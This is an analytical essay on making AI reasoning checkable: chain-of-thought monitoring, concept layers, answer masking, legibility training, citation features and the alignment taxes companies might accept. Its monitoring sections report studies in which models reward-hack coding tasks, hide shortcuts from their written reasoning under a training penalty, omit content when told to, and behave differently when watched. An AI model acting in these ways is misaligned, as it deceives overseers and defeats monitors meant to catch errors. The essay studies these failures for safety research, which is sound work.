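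An independent test gave a negative result. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Steerling-8B identify patients who needed urgent care, then tried to correct its mistakes by editing the concepts most associated with each kind of emergency. The table shows the results for 132 urgent cases written by a physician. The model had caught 47 of them before the edits.

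| Edit | Missed cases corrected | Correct cases lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off relevant concepts | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

The difference between the two edits could easily have arisen by chance. Basu and colleagues conclude that the labelled concepts contribute very little to the model's output. They also point out that 99.92% of concept activations were close to zero, but this would be expected even if the concepts mattered. The layer in its final form uses at most 32 labelled concepts for each token, and the remaining 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is about 27.

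The task was also a poor one for showing that edits can help, because Steerling-8B could barely tell urgent cases from harmless ones. Over all 400 cases in the study, it flagged 35% of the urgent cases and 30% of the harmless ones. If each edit had simply made the model answer again at random with the same rate of alarms, it would have corrected about 36% of the missed cases and lost about 64% of the correct ones. The random edits came close to these figures. The test therefore shows that editing concepts did not fix the model's medical errors, but it is weaker evidence about tasks the model can do.

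Basu and colleagues describe the concept library as medical, but the company built it from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing, so it may lack concepts specific enough for these emergencies. A better test would use a task the model usually gets right. It would edit the concepts with the largest stated contributions and compare the effect on the answer with the effect of equally large edits to other concepts.

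### Fixed tasks, harder tasks and training

Whether the loss shrinks depends on what stays the same. On the same task, it usually falls in percentage points as models improve, partly because there are fewer points to lose. All four of Fan's models scored 90% or more on school word problems with ordinary chain of thought, and none lost more than 4 points with JSON.

People usually want stronger models for harder tasks, though, and the loss can reappear there. Opus 4.7 lost only 5.3 points on the AIME, but its wrong answers rose from 5 to 12. Even if chance explains part of that rise, it shows why a small loss in points can matter a great deal for a model that rarely makes mistakes. Measuring this trend would require tests that get harder as models improve, so that each model solves about the same share without the constraint. None of the format studies used such tests.

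Training a model to use a design can change the result more than using a stronger model, so the performance loss after training can't be inferred from the loss with prompting alone. THINC went from a 17-point loss after imitation training to a 13-point gain after reinforcement learning, although some of that gain may come from the extra mathematics training. Training also improved visual programs, but it improved the end-to-end system they were compared with too, and the gap hardly changed.

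Among the designs that restrict how a model reaches its answer, only the Guide Labs models have a published comparison with matching unconstrained versions across a range of sizes. The models in the technical report's main runs and the PRISM models keep a residual that bypasses the concepts or prototypes, and results conflict for concept layers that have no residual. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for visual programs, text assembled from source sentences, constrained quoting or isolated sub-questions. The 4.2-point loss from isolating sub-questions comes from prompting one model in 2023. The clinical study of quotes tested 14 models, but it measured support rather than the accuracy lost by quoting, and GPT-5-mini slightly outperformed the larger GPT-5.4. For reasoning in code, there are results for two small sizes of THINC, too few to establish a trend.

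## Can ordinary written reasoning give the same assurance for less?

The designs covered so far all restrict how a model reaches its answer. The main alternative is to let the model reason freely in writing and have a monitor, either a person or another model, read the text. Most strong models already write out their reasoning, so this approach requires no redesign and need not lower accuracy, and the main extra work is reading the text.

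A monitor also has a narrower job than someone who checks every piece of evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model relied on a hint. The written reasoning doesn't have to be complete for a monitor to do this. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the working.

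### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In some, researchers add something such as a hint and check whether a monitor can identify from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. In others, experts list the possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor must identify which one the model used. The rest test whether a monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

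The score is roughly the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Suppose a user's remark that the margin went up determined 10 out of 100 answers. A monitor that catches 8 of these and clears 81 of the other 90 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The remark still determined 2 of the 83 answers it clears, so the rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. The cleared answers are much better as a group, but the user has no proof about any single one.

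In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Extra computation helped the monitor more when it could read the reasoning. OpenAI's explanation is that training rewards reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer and doesn't penalize what the model writes in that reasoning. Two of its largest reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, though two runs can't rule out a decline at larger scale.

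Scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that a model is trying to please the user. Trying to please the user is the failure to worry about when a user says that the margin went up, so a good average score gives little assurance in that case.

Asking a model a follow-up question can reveal more about how it reached its answer. For example, OpenAI asked a model, after it had answered, whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitors improved when they could read the model's reasoning about this question, and improved less when they saw only its reply. Follow-up questions require extra computation only for answers someone wants to check.

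Guan and colleagues later corrected part of the analysis. Some of the tests compare how often a behaviour occurs with and without a hint, using 30 attempts each. If the hint has no effect, the behaviour will still appear more often with it about half the time by chance, and the original analysis kept those cases. The new version uses 18 of the 30 attempts to select cases and the other 12 to score them. With this change, an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run turned out to be noise. The model had mostly stopped showing the behaviour, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect.

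### The monitorability tax

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can work out more without writing it down. To study this, OpenAI trained models whose initial training computation varied about 100-fold, then gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

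The smaller model needs more computation to match the larger one. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax, and also uses the term for the small loss in capability from using the smaller model with the same amount of computation as the larger one. Suppose computation per token is proportional to the number of weights. If a model with 100 billion weights needs 1,000 tokens for a problem and a model with 10 billion needs 15,000, the smaller model uses 1.5 times as much computation. With that much computation, the larger model could write 1,500 tokens and would probably give slightly better answers, but its reasoning would be harder to monitor.

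OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks. The comparison ignores waiting time, and a faster model writing 15,000 tokens in sequence will often take longer than a slower one writing 1,000.

### When the answer does not need the reasoning

A monitor learns less from a model's written reasoning if the model would have given the same answer without it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues compared models' answers with and without written reasoning. They found that larger models more often gave the same answer either way, and concluded that these models' reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks studied.

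How much the written reasoning affects the answer also depends on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that the small model Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly in at least three steps. They put an error into one step, removed everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Task set | Ordinary accuracy | Followed the error to a wrong answer |
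|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers used numerical errors on GSM8K and verbal errors, such as a confident false claim, on the other two sets. To separate the effect of error type from that of difficulty, they also tried verbal errors on GSM8K, which the model followed in 6.5% of cases, and numerical errors on a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, which it followed in 64.5%. They conclude that difficulty accounts for nearly all the explained variation. But the model followed verbal errors in at most about 24% of cases on that arithmetic task, so the type of error also mattered there.

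Jia and Mu argue that monitoring written reasoning fails on easy tasks because the model ignores its reasoning, which makes the text uninformative, and on hard tasks because errors spread before a monitor can intervene. Both claims seem too strong. When the model ignored an error that someone else had inserted into its reasoning on an easy problem, it could still see the question and may have recomputed the right value. This doesn't show that the model's own reasoning would mislead a reader. On hard tasks, reading the reasoning is most useful because it determines the answer, and a monitor can usually read it before anyone acts on that answer.

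Correcting an error helps a reader only if the model does so openly. The experiment can't establish how often that happened. When the model did not follow the error, a judge model classed the correction as silent in 4% to 89% of cases, depending on the judge's instructions. A small model trained for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, followed errors less often than Gemma. Better models may therefore look less dependent on their reasoning in this test partly because they are better at catching mistakes.

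### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Training can also change how much the written reasoning reveals. A model rewarded for passing a check sometimes finds a way to pass without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the written reasoning too.

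According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. Counting only the mentions would therefore have suggested that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

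In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small run. The reasoning still mentioned about 64% of the shortcuts at the end, so a monitor would have remained useful but much less reliable than before. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

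This problem affects code run by an interpreter less, because the interpreter carries out only the steps written in the code. A model can leave a step out of its written reasoning and still carry it out internally.

### What newer models can do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before their release. In December 2026, its researchers reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

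One of these properties is how much a model needs to write. Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Comparing two profit margins takes far less than six minutes, so a current model does not need written reasoning for it, and any reasoning it writes may have little to do with how it got the answer.

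New model designs may be contributing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. In general, this technique runs the same layers of the network several times before producing the next token, which adds computation without adding text.

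AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions. Monitors that saw only a model's actions missed more unwanted behaviour in recent models than in earlier ones. In some tests, models behaved differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them, which makes monitoring tests in general harder to trust.

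AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Its findings are compatible with OpenAI's, because longer reasoning can be easier to monitor than shorter reasoning from the same model, even as newer models need less reasoning for a given task.

### Forcing the answer through the text

A compromise is to keep the reasoning in ordinary language but try to make the answer depend on it. CASE, the method by Wang and colleagues that stops answer tokens from drawing directly on the question, takes this approach, using both training and masking.

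The training uses four kinds of examples. The first pairs a question with sound reasoning and the right answer. The second pairs the same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, which the model has to give. The third pairs sound reasoning with a question that contains a misleading hint, and the fourth leaves out the question. To do well on all four, the model has to follow the reasoning, whatever the question suggests.

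CASE averaged 74.9% accuracy across three small models and four sets of questions, compared with 70.3% for the untouched models. The gain includes the benefit of extra training, and on ARC-Challenge the mask itself lowered accuracy by about two points. In a speed test, CASE took 4.55 seconds per question, about 45% longer than the untouched model's 3.14 seconds.

To test whether the answer depended on the reasoning, the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots. On the easier school science questions, this changed 4.2% of the unmodified Llama model's answers and 63.6% of the answers with CASE. Nearly all of the difference came from the mask, which raised the figure to 61.0% without any training. But a large change is almost guaranteed when the mask hides the question and dots replace the reasoning, because the model has to guess from the answer options and most of its guesses will differ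 from its original answers.

Even with the mask, information about the question can reach the answer through the hidden states, and an experiment with yes/no questions suggests that it does. Wang and colleagues masked the whole question, kept the text of the reasoning fixed and swapped in a different question. The answer changed in 65% of cases. The mask blocked the direct path from the question to the answer, so the changes must have come through the hidden states or from randomness in how the model picks its words. For their main tests on these questions, they masked only 80% of the question, since the model otherwise couldn't tell which statement it had to judge. Accuracy was 76.6% with 80% of the question masked and 71.4% with all of it masked.

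Deleting the question should stop this leak, and accuracy was only 0.6 points below CASE on the easier science questions (three questions out of 500) and 1.2 points below on ARC-Challenge (six out of 500). But the tests of whether the answer depended on the reasoning gave puzzling results. When dots replaced the reasoning, the model kept its original answer in 62.6% of cases on the easier questions, which is hard to explain if it could see only the answer options.

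Markovian training, from *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri et al., 2024), builds this strict condition into training. The model writes its reasoning with the question in view, then has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that makes the right answer more probable than an untrained model's reasoning does. The trained model was much more accurate than the untrained one on school word problems, and its predictions were more sensitive to edits in the reasoning. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by hiding the question at the answer stage would require a comparison with an equally trained model that could still see it.

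Even a perfect bottleneck of this sort has the same weakness as a selector's snippet, because a model that has seen the user's remark can first choose "yes" and then write a plausible argument for it.

### The cost of readable reasoning

Even if a model's answer has to pass through its written reasoning, that reasoning is of little use for checking the model if people can't follow it. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024), from OpenAI, found that training a model only to get school math word problems right can make its solutions harder for people to check.

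The remedy was to train a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier, which learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover has an honest role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a separate role, in which it is rewarded for wrong ones that the verifier accepts. The wrong solutions give the verifier harder cases to learn from. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the prover's honest solutions. But the prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss known as the legibility tax.

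One way to avoid the loss of performance would be to let one model solve the problem freely and have another rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. This may be enough for mathematics, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It would not be enough for checking the use of evidence, because the rewritten solution, like citations added after writing, could point to evidence the first model didn't use.

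More recent work suggests that readable reasoning need not cost accuracy. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about the output that follows. In the earlier notation, where z is the question, x the reasoning and y the output, they sample several pairs of reasoning and output for each question and give each pair the reward

r = (1/|y|) · log [ p(y | z, x) / p̄(y | z) ],

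where |y| is the length of the output in tokens and p̄(y | z) is the average probability of that output over all the sampled reasoning. Suppose that one piece of reasoning gives the one-token output "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, so "yes" after the first piece earns log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If both pieces gave "yes" a probability of 0.9, the reward would be zero, because the choice of reasoning would make no difference.

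The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write shorter reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, a judge gave the shorter reasoning 3.48 out of 4 for completeness and readability, down from 3.79. Training with the new reward recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On AIME mathematics problems, which were not used in training, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the saving. Accuracy on the AIME and on a harder version of MMLU stayed the same or improved.

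The losses were modest to begin with, and a judge's rating doesn't show what caused an answer. Reasoning that merely states the answer could also earn a high reward, though the better ratings suggest the model learned more than this. A harder test used a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks without mentioning it. After the new training, its cheating fell from 86% of tasks to 27%, and the share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1% to 37%. However, the model could still see the question when it answered.

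### What the same budget buys

The options support different conclusions. The table applies them to the margin question, with a user who has said that the margin probably rose.

| Option | What a reader can conclude | What remains open | Evidence on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning with a monitor | The text shows no sign that the remark decided the answer | Influences the model did not write down | Reading, plus more computation if a smaller model reasons for longer |
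| Mask between question and answer | The answer did not draw directly on the masked question | Hidden states, and how the reasoning came about | About 45% more time and two points of accuracy in single tests |
| Answer from the text alone | The answer depends only on the text and anything left visible | Whether the model wrote the text to fit an answer | 0.6 to 1.2 points below the mask, possibly by chance |
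| Isolated sub-questions | The remark did not reach whoever looked up the figures | The wording of the sub-questions and the final step | 4.2 points below chain of thought for one 2023 model |
| Program run by an interpreter | The answer follows from the code and its figures | Whether the figures and the formula are right | Large gains on puzzles, large losses on everyday language |

None of the studies compares these options using equal total resources, so the last column can't be used to rank them. The losses were measured on different models and tasks, and the monitoring studies measure the monitor's accuracy rather than the accuracy of the answers.

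Some comparisons are still possible for a particular question. If there is money for one more model call, it could be used to have a monitor read the reasoning behind the margin answer, or to rerun the system with the 2025 profit changed from 30 to 22. If the answer stays "yes" in the rerun, the system didn't use the figure properly, even if its reasoning looked flawless. But the rerun tests only that figure, while a monitor might notice something nobody thought to test, such as a plan to agree with the user. A program that compares the margins costs less than either model call.

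A monitor cannot run a formula or change a single figure to check a judgment such as whether the chief executive's letter sounds evasive. It can still read the model's reasoning alongside the letter and judge whether the reasoning is sound, but it cannot establish that the model reached its view through that reasoning.

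## Would AI companies adopt these designs?

Monitoring written reasoning requires little of companies, because their models already produce the text. The other designs require changing a product, and the company or its customers must accept the drawbacks. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides such drawbacks, which he calls taxes, into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss in what the model can do. A development tax is the effort and money spent making the model safer, such as researchers' time and payments to people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the model is ready for release.

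Researchers usually measure a performance tax as a fall in benchmark scores. Leike suggests measuring how much extra computation the safer model needs to get back to the original score. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on one task in ten, the tax is 30%, because three of the four are extra. (Leike's figure for this case is 40%, which counts all four.)

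On this scale, CaMeL, the system that tracks where an agent's data came from, has a tax of almost 200%, and its task completion rate was still seven percentage points lower than the unprotected system's. Some losses remain however many times the system runs, because a stage that discards information the answer needs will discard it every time.

The other two taxes depend on whether the design can be added to an existing model or has to be built in from the start. Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that cost didn't depend on the size of the model. The first round of this training took about nine months, but by the time of Leike's post, OpenAI could reuse enough data and code to do it in three. A citation feature can similarly carry over from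 one model to the next. The concept layer in Steerling-8B has to be included from the start of training, so a company would have to build it into every new base model.

### How large a tax could a company pay?

Leike thinks a performance loss of even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to a rival's model. One of his examples is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely used. He acknowledges that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

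Leike concludes that a far higher cost, tenfold or even hundredfold, could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, which do not have to win customers. If this research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%. The argument assumes that the tax doesn't grow much from one generation to the next, since otherwise the costs would compound.

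CaMeL's tax would be far too high by the first standard and easily acceptable by the second. Most customers fall somewhere between, because computation is only part of what an answer costs them. Suppose an AI answer about a contract costs $1 and correcting a wrong answer costs $200. Tripling the computation adds $2 per answer. Losing four percentage points of accuracy adds $8 on average (0.04 × $200), unless someone catches the extra mistakes first. With a free chatbot for casual questions, a mistake costs the company much less, and tripling the computation may be the larger expense.

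There is some evidence that business customers put performance first. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that these customers chose models for performance more than price. When older models became much cheaper, customers mostly moved to the newest one instead of using the older ones to save money. But only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, so a company with a slightly weaker model may lose customers more slowly than Leike's argument suggests.

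If computation became more expensive, the extra computation could cost more than the loss of accuracy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a forecast by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computation could become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years, as demand from AI systems prices out less valuable uses. After a tenfold rise, tripling the computation in the contract example would add $20 per answer, which is more than the lower accuracy would cost.

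### Features adopted for better results

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the best case as having no tax, so nobody has a reason to deploy the less safe system. The tax can also be negative, meaning that a safety method improves performance. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *The case for a negative alignment tax* discusses whether other safety methods could also improve performance. If they can, companies will adopt them even if they care little about safety, but only in the form that improves results.

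Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all let their models write and run Python, and the early gains of Faithful CoT and PAL over chain of thought explain why. But these products leave out the bottleneck that made Faithful CoT checkable, because the model decides when to use code, reads the output and then writes the answer itself.

Research agents with separate contexts are another example. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among several others, each with its own context. On the company's internal test, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. Customers have therefore had access to a design that costs nearly four times as much as a single agent. Anthropic says the task must be valuable enough to justify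 paying for the better performance. The extra tokens were not spent to make the system's use of evidence checkable. A separate agent adds the citations after the report is finished, which is post hoc attribution.

OpenAI took a different approach with deep research, launched in February 2025. It trained a single model by reinforcement learning on tasks that involve browsing and running code. The resulting agent writes reports with citations that readers can follow, but its design is closer to the end-to-end systems that modular programs were meant to replace.

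### Citations as a product

Citations, which Anthropic added to its programming interface in January 2025, is the clearest case of a feature adopted to make an AI system's outputs easier to check. Anthropic (2025) presented it as a way to get "more verifiable, trustworthy outputs".

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature in which software divides each document into sentences and the model marks which of them support a claim. The software then converts the marks into locations and copies out the text, so the model can't misquote it. For the margin question, the response might contain the claim that profit was 30, with a pointer to the exact characters in the 2025 report. An earlier version of the documentation stated that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents".

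That guarantee covers only the pointer. The launch announcement also claims that Claude relies on the referenced passages, describing them as the ones it "uses to generate responses". The documented mechanism doesn't establish this, since a model can also answer from memory and mark a sentence that matches.

The model can also leave claims uncited. Anthropic advises developers who need a source for every extracted value to check for one themselves, because the interface doesn't guarantee it. If a prompt asks for only JSON, the response may contain few or no citations, so the required format can make the output harder to check. The suggested remedy is to have the model write plain lines of text and use ordinary code to convert them into structured data.

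Anthropic's Citations feature costs little to use. It slightly increases the number of input tokens, but the copied passages don't count as output tokens, so it can be cheaper than asking a model to type out quotes. It may also improve results. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Grounds Claude Outputs with New Seamless Citations Feature* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, recall accuracy was up to 15% better than with most of the systems customers had built themselves. A customer in finance said that it no longer needed elaborate prompts about references and that its research had become more accurate. This evidence consists of a seller's figures and a testimonial, and it compares Citations with other ways of citing, so it doesn't show how citing affects performance compared with not citing.

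Google and OpenAI sell similar features. Google's Gemini interface can search the web and return data linking parts of the answer to web pages. Google says this reduces factual errors, gives access to recent information, and builds user trust by showing sources. OpenAI's web search tool attaches links to positions in the answer, and the company requires developers to make these links visible and clickable. In all of these products, the model can still reason without relying on the tool.

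| Feature | What the software controls | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Citations | Each cited passage exists in the documents | Whether it supports the claim, and what the uncited text rests on |
| Google's and OpenAI's search citations | Each link belongs to a stretch of the answer | Whether the page supports that stretch or influenced it |
| Code execution | The output comes from running the code | Whether the answer comes from the output |
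| Research agents with separate contexts | What each agent can read | How the lead agent words the tasks and writes the report |

In the cases on record, companies have therefore accepted large computation costs for better results, and very small costs for citations that a reader can follow. None of these products shows a company giving up accuracy, or paying several times as much for computation, mainly so that readers can check how the system reached an answer.

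### Ought and Elicit

Three organisations made checkable reasoning their main business. Ought, which ran the experiments on splitting tasks among people, developed Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. Its founders wanted to build it from steps that people understand, and to supervise each step, instead of training one system on final outcomes. They expected to need some end-to-end training but thought that reducing it would help.

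In February 2025, Elicit announced that it had raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million and that more than 400,000 researchers used it every month. Its customers included a diagnostics company that analyses studies in its field and a consulting firm that advises governments and businesses. In a January 2025 post, Elicit argued that reinforcement learning might improve language models for now but couldn't deliver safe intelligence in the long term.

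The founders were still pursuing the idea in mid-2026. In *Radically Better Reasoning* (2026), an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, they discuss supervising the reasoning process and building models of a research question that let users inspect evidence and causes. The interview presents this as a response to leading AI models becoming more powerful and less transparent. It also covers token costs, which matter to a company whose system takes many small steps to produce each answer.

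The announced figures are good evidence of demand for research tools that attach sources, but weaker evidence that customers will pay for tools built so that their use of evidence can be checked. The announcement doesn't give the number of paying users, and researchers might choose Elicit because it saves time on literature reviews. The figures also don't compare Elicit with an unconstrained system, so they can't show how much accuracy it gives up.

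### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, was willing to give up more. It says it spent many months on dead ends before settling on cognitive emulation, a plan for AI systems that solve tasks by following the same reasoning steps as people. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes systems built from separate components, with language models used sparingly and for specific jobs. Users could read and correct each step.

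Conjecture accepted that such systems would be less powerful than the superintelligence other companies were aiming for, and added, "this is the point". It argued that nobody knew a safe way to build the more powerful systems. In Leike's terms, it proposed to accept a performance tax with no upper limit, because the gap would widen as other systems improved. Conjecture expected the readable systems to work at a human level on ordinary tasks, but the introduction contains no measurements of their performance on them.

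The commercial version was *Tactics*, a programming tool. Conjecture offered customers the ability to "review every step of the process" and invited new partners. In March 2026, Connor Leahy, the company's co-founder and chief executive, announced that the Conjecture project was ending. He joined ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for governments to prevent superintelligence.

Start-ups fail for many reasons, so the closure doesn't show that the design sacrificed too much performance. But Conjecture left no widely used product that would show the opposite. Leahy's next job fits Leike's argument that companies in a competitive market can't accept large alignment taxes unless the same standards apply to everyone.

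### Guide Labs and Clarity

Guide Labs, the most recent of the three, launched a chat service called Clarity on 3 June 2026 as an invitation-only research preview. Clarity runs on a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions. The company was looking for partners to develop versions for particular industries.

A panel next to each answer lists the concepts that contributed to it, and users can amplify or suppress a concept. In one demonstration, the model describes a computer scientist as a man. After the user suppresses a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description becomes gender-neutral. The company writes that people can now be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. One rewritten description is weak evidence for this claim, because a model can use neutral words and still rank candidates unfairly.

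The panel also shows the passages in the training data that most resemble the generated text. Julius Adebayo writes in his essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated March 2026) that the company can trace which training documents "drove" an output. The company acknowledges in its technical report that resemblance doesn't show that a document drove the output. At launch, Clarity also lacked input attribution, which links an answer to the relevant parts of the user's text.

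Guide Labs promotes its design to customers partly as a way to control a model's outputs. Adebayo reports that suppressing concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than training on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. If that holds up in real use, a company might adopt the design to save on safety training, which would lower its development tax. Adebayo also writes that interpretability and performance do not conflict, but Steerling-8B scored about six points below the average of similar-sized models. Guide Labs has a working product in an invitation-only preview, but there is not yet evidence of how many customers want it.

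### What the leading companies have committed to

The strongest statement in favour of accepting a monitorability tax (the cost of using a smaller model that reasons for longer) comes from OpenAI, which wrote in December 2025 that doing so "may become necessary" as models improve and take on higher-stakes work. The statement is a forecast about what safety might require, and it doesn't include how large a tax OpenAI would accept or what would trigger the decision. OpenAI also called on researchers across the industry to preserve monitorability "as long as possible" and planned to use its tests to inform later decisions about models and data.

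Google's policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning is more concrete, since it affects how the company trains them. It may reduce performance if penalties would have improved training, but Google hasn't published an estimate. Researchers from several leading companies have made broader recommendations, though these don't bind their employers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), they urged developers to measure how readable reasoning is and to weigh the results when deciding how to train and release models.

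Later decisions give reason to doubt that AI companies would adopt these designs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly does some of its reasoning outside the written text, which suggests that the company accepted less visible reasoning in exchange for better or faster results. The press reports don't cover whether OpenAI considered a more readable version or how much quality or speed that version would have lost.

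In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) lists this among the complaints of the statement's organisers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead. The decision shows that a company that presents itself as focused on safety won't promise to bear an open-ended delay alone. But a pause is the most extreme form of time-to-deployment tax, so the decision is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept, say, 45% more computation.

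Some employees want governments to change these incentives. Clark reports that about 1,337 of them asked the US to help pace AI progress. The EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax credits the researcher Paul Christiano with a related distinction between reducing the tax and getting companies to accept it, either by persuading them individually or by helping them coordinate. If all companies had to bear the same tax, none would lose customers to a rival that didn't, and they could accept a much higher one than Leike's 10%.

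### Customers who have to check

In some professions, an answer that nobody can check may be worth very little. In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer who has to look up every case anyway will value a link to it. Avoiding one mistake could also save enough money to pay for a lot of computation.

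However, lawyers have bought tools without strong guarantees. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that searched for sources and cited them. The products gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support their answers, 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better. These products were already on sale, so at least some customers accepted sources they could check themselves, without a guarantee that the answers depended on those sources.

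In medicine, OpenEvidence said in July 2025 that more than 40% of US physicians used its service, which answers their questions with citations to medical journals. The service is free to doctors and earns money from advertising. Doctors find cited answers useful, but the figure doesn't show what they or their hospitals would pay for them, or whether they would accept a slower or less accurate system in return for stronger guarantees.

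A US lending rule comes closer to requiring reliance. A lender that rejects an applicant must be able to give the main reasons, and the official commentary on the rule requires these to describe the factors the lender actually considered. If a language model rejected someone for one reason but cited another that the file also supported, the lender's notice to the applicant would be wrong even though the citation supported the decision. But a lender can meet the rule with a simple scoring formula, so it may keep language models out of the decision instead of paying for a checkable one.

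The EU's AI Act applies a broader standard to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Providers must design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The systems must also keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

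These duties don't require an interpreter, exact quotes or isolated sub-questions. A provider might try to meet them with documentation, logs and a person who reviews each decision. The accuracy requirement could also count against a design that makes more mistakes. The law could still help checkable designs, because every company selling a high-risk system in the EU would face the same duties.

Companies have more time before that happens. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, a European company that buys a more checkable system for these uses will mostly do so because its customers, insurers or other laws require it.
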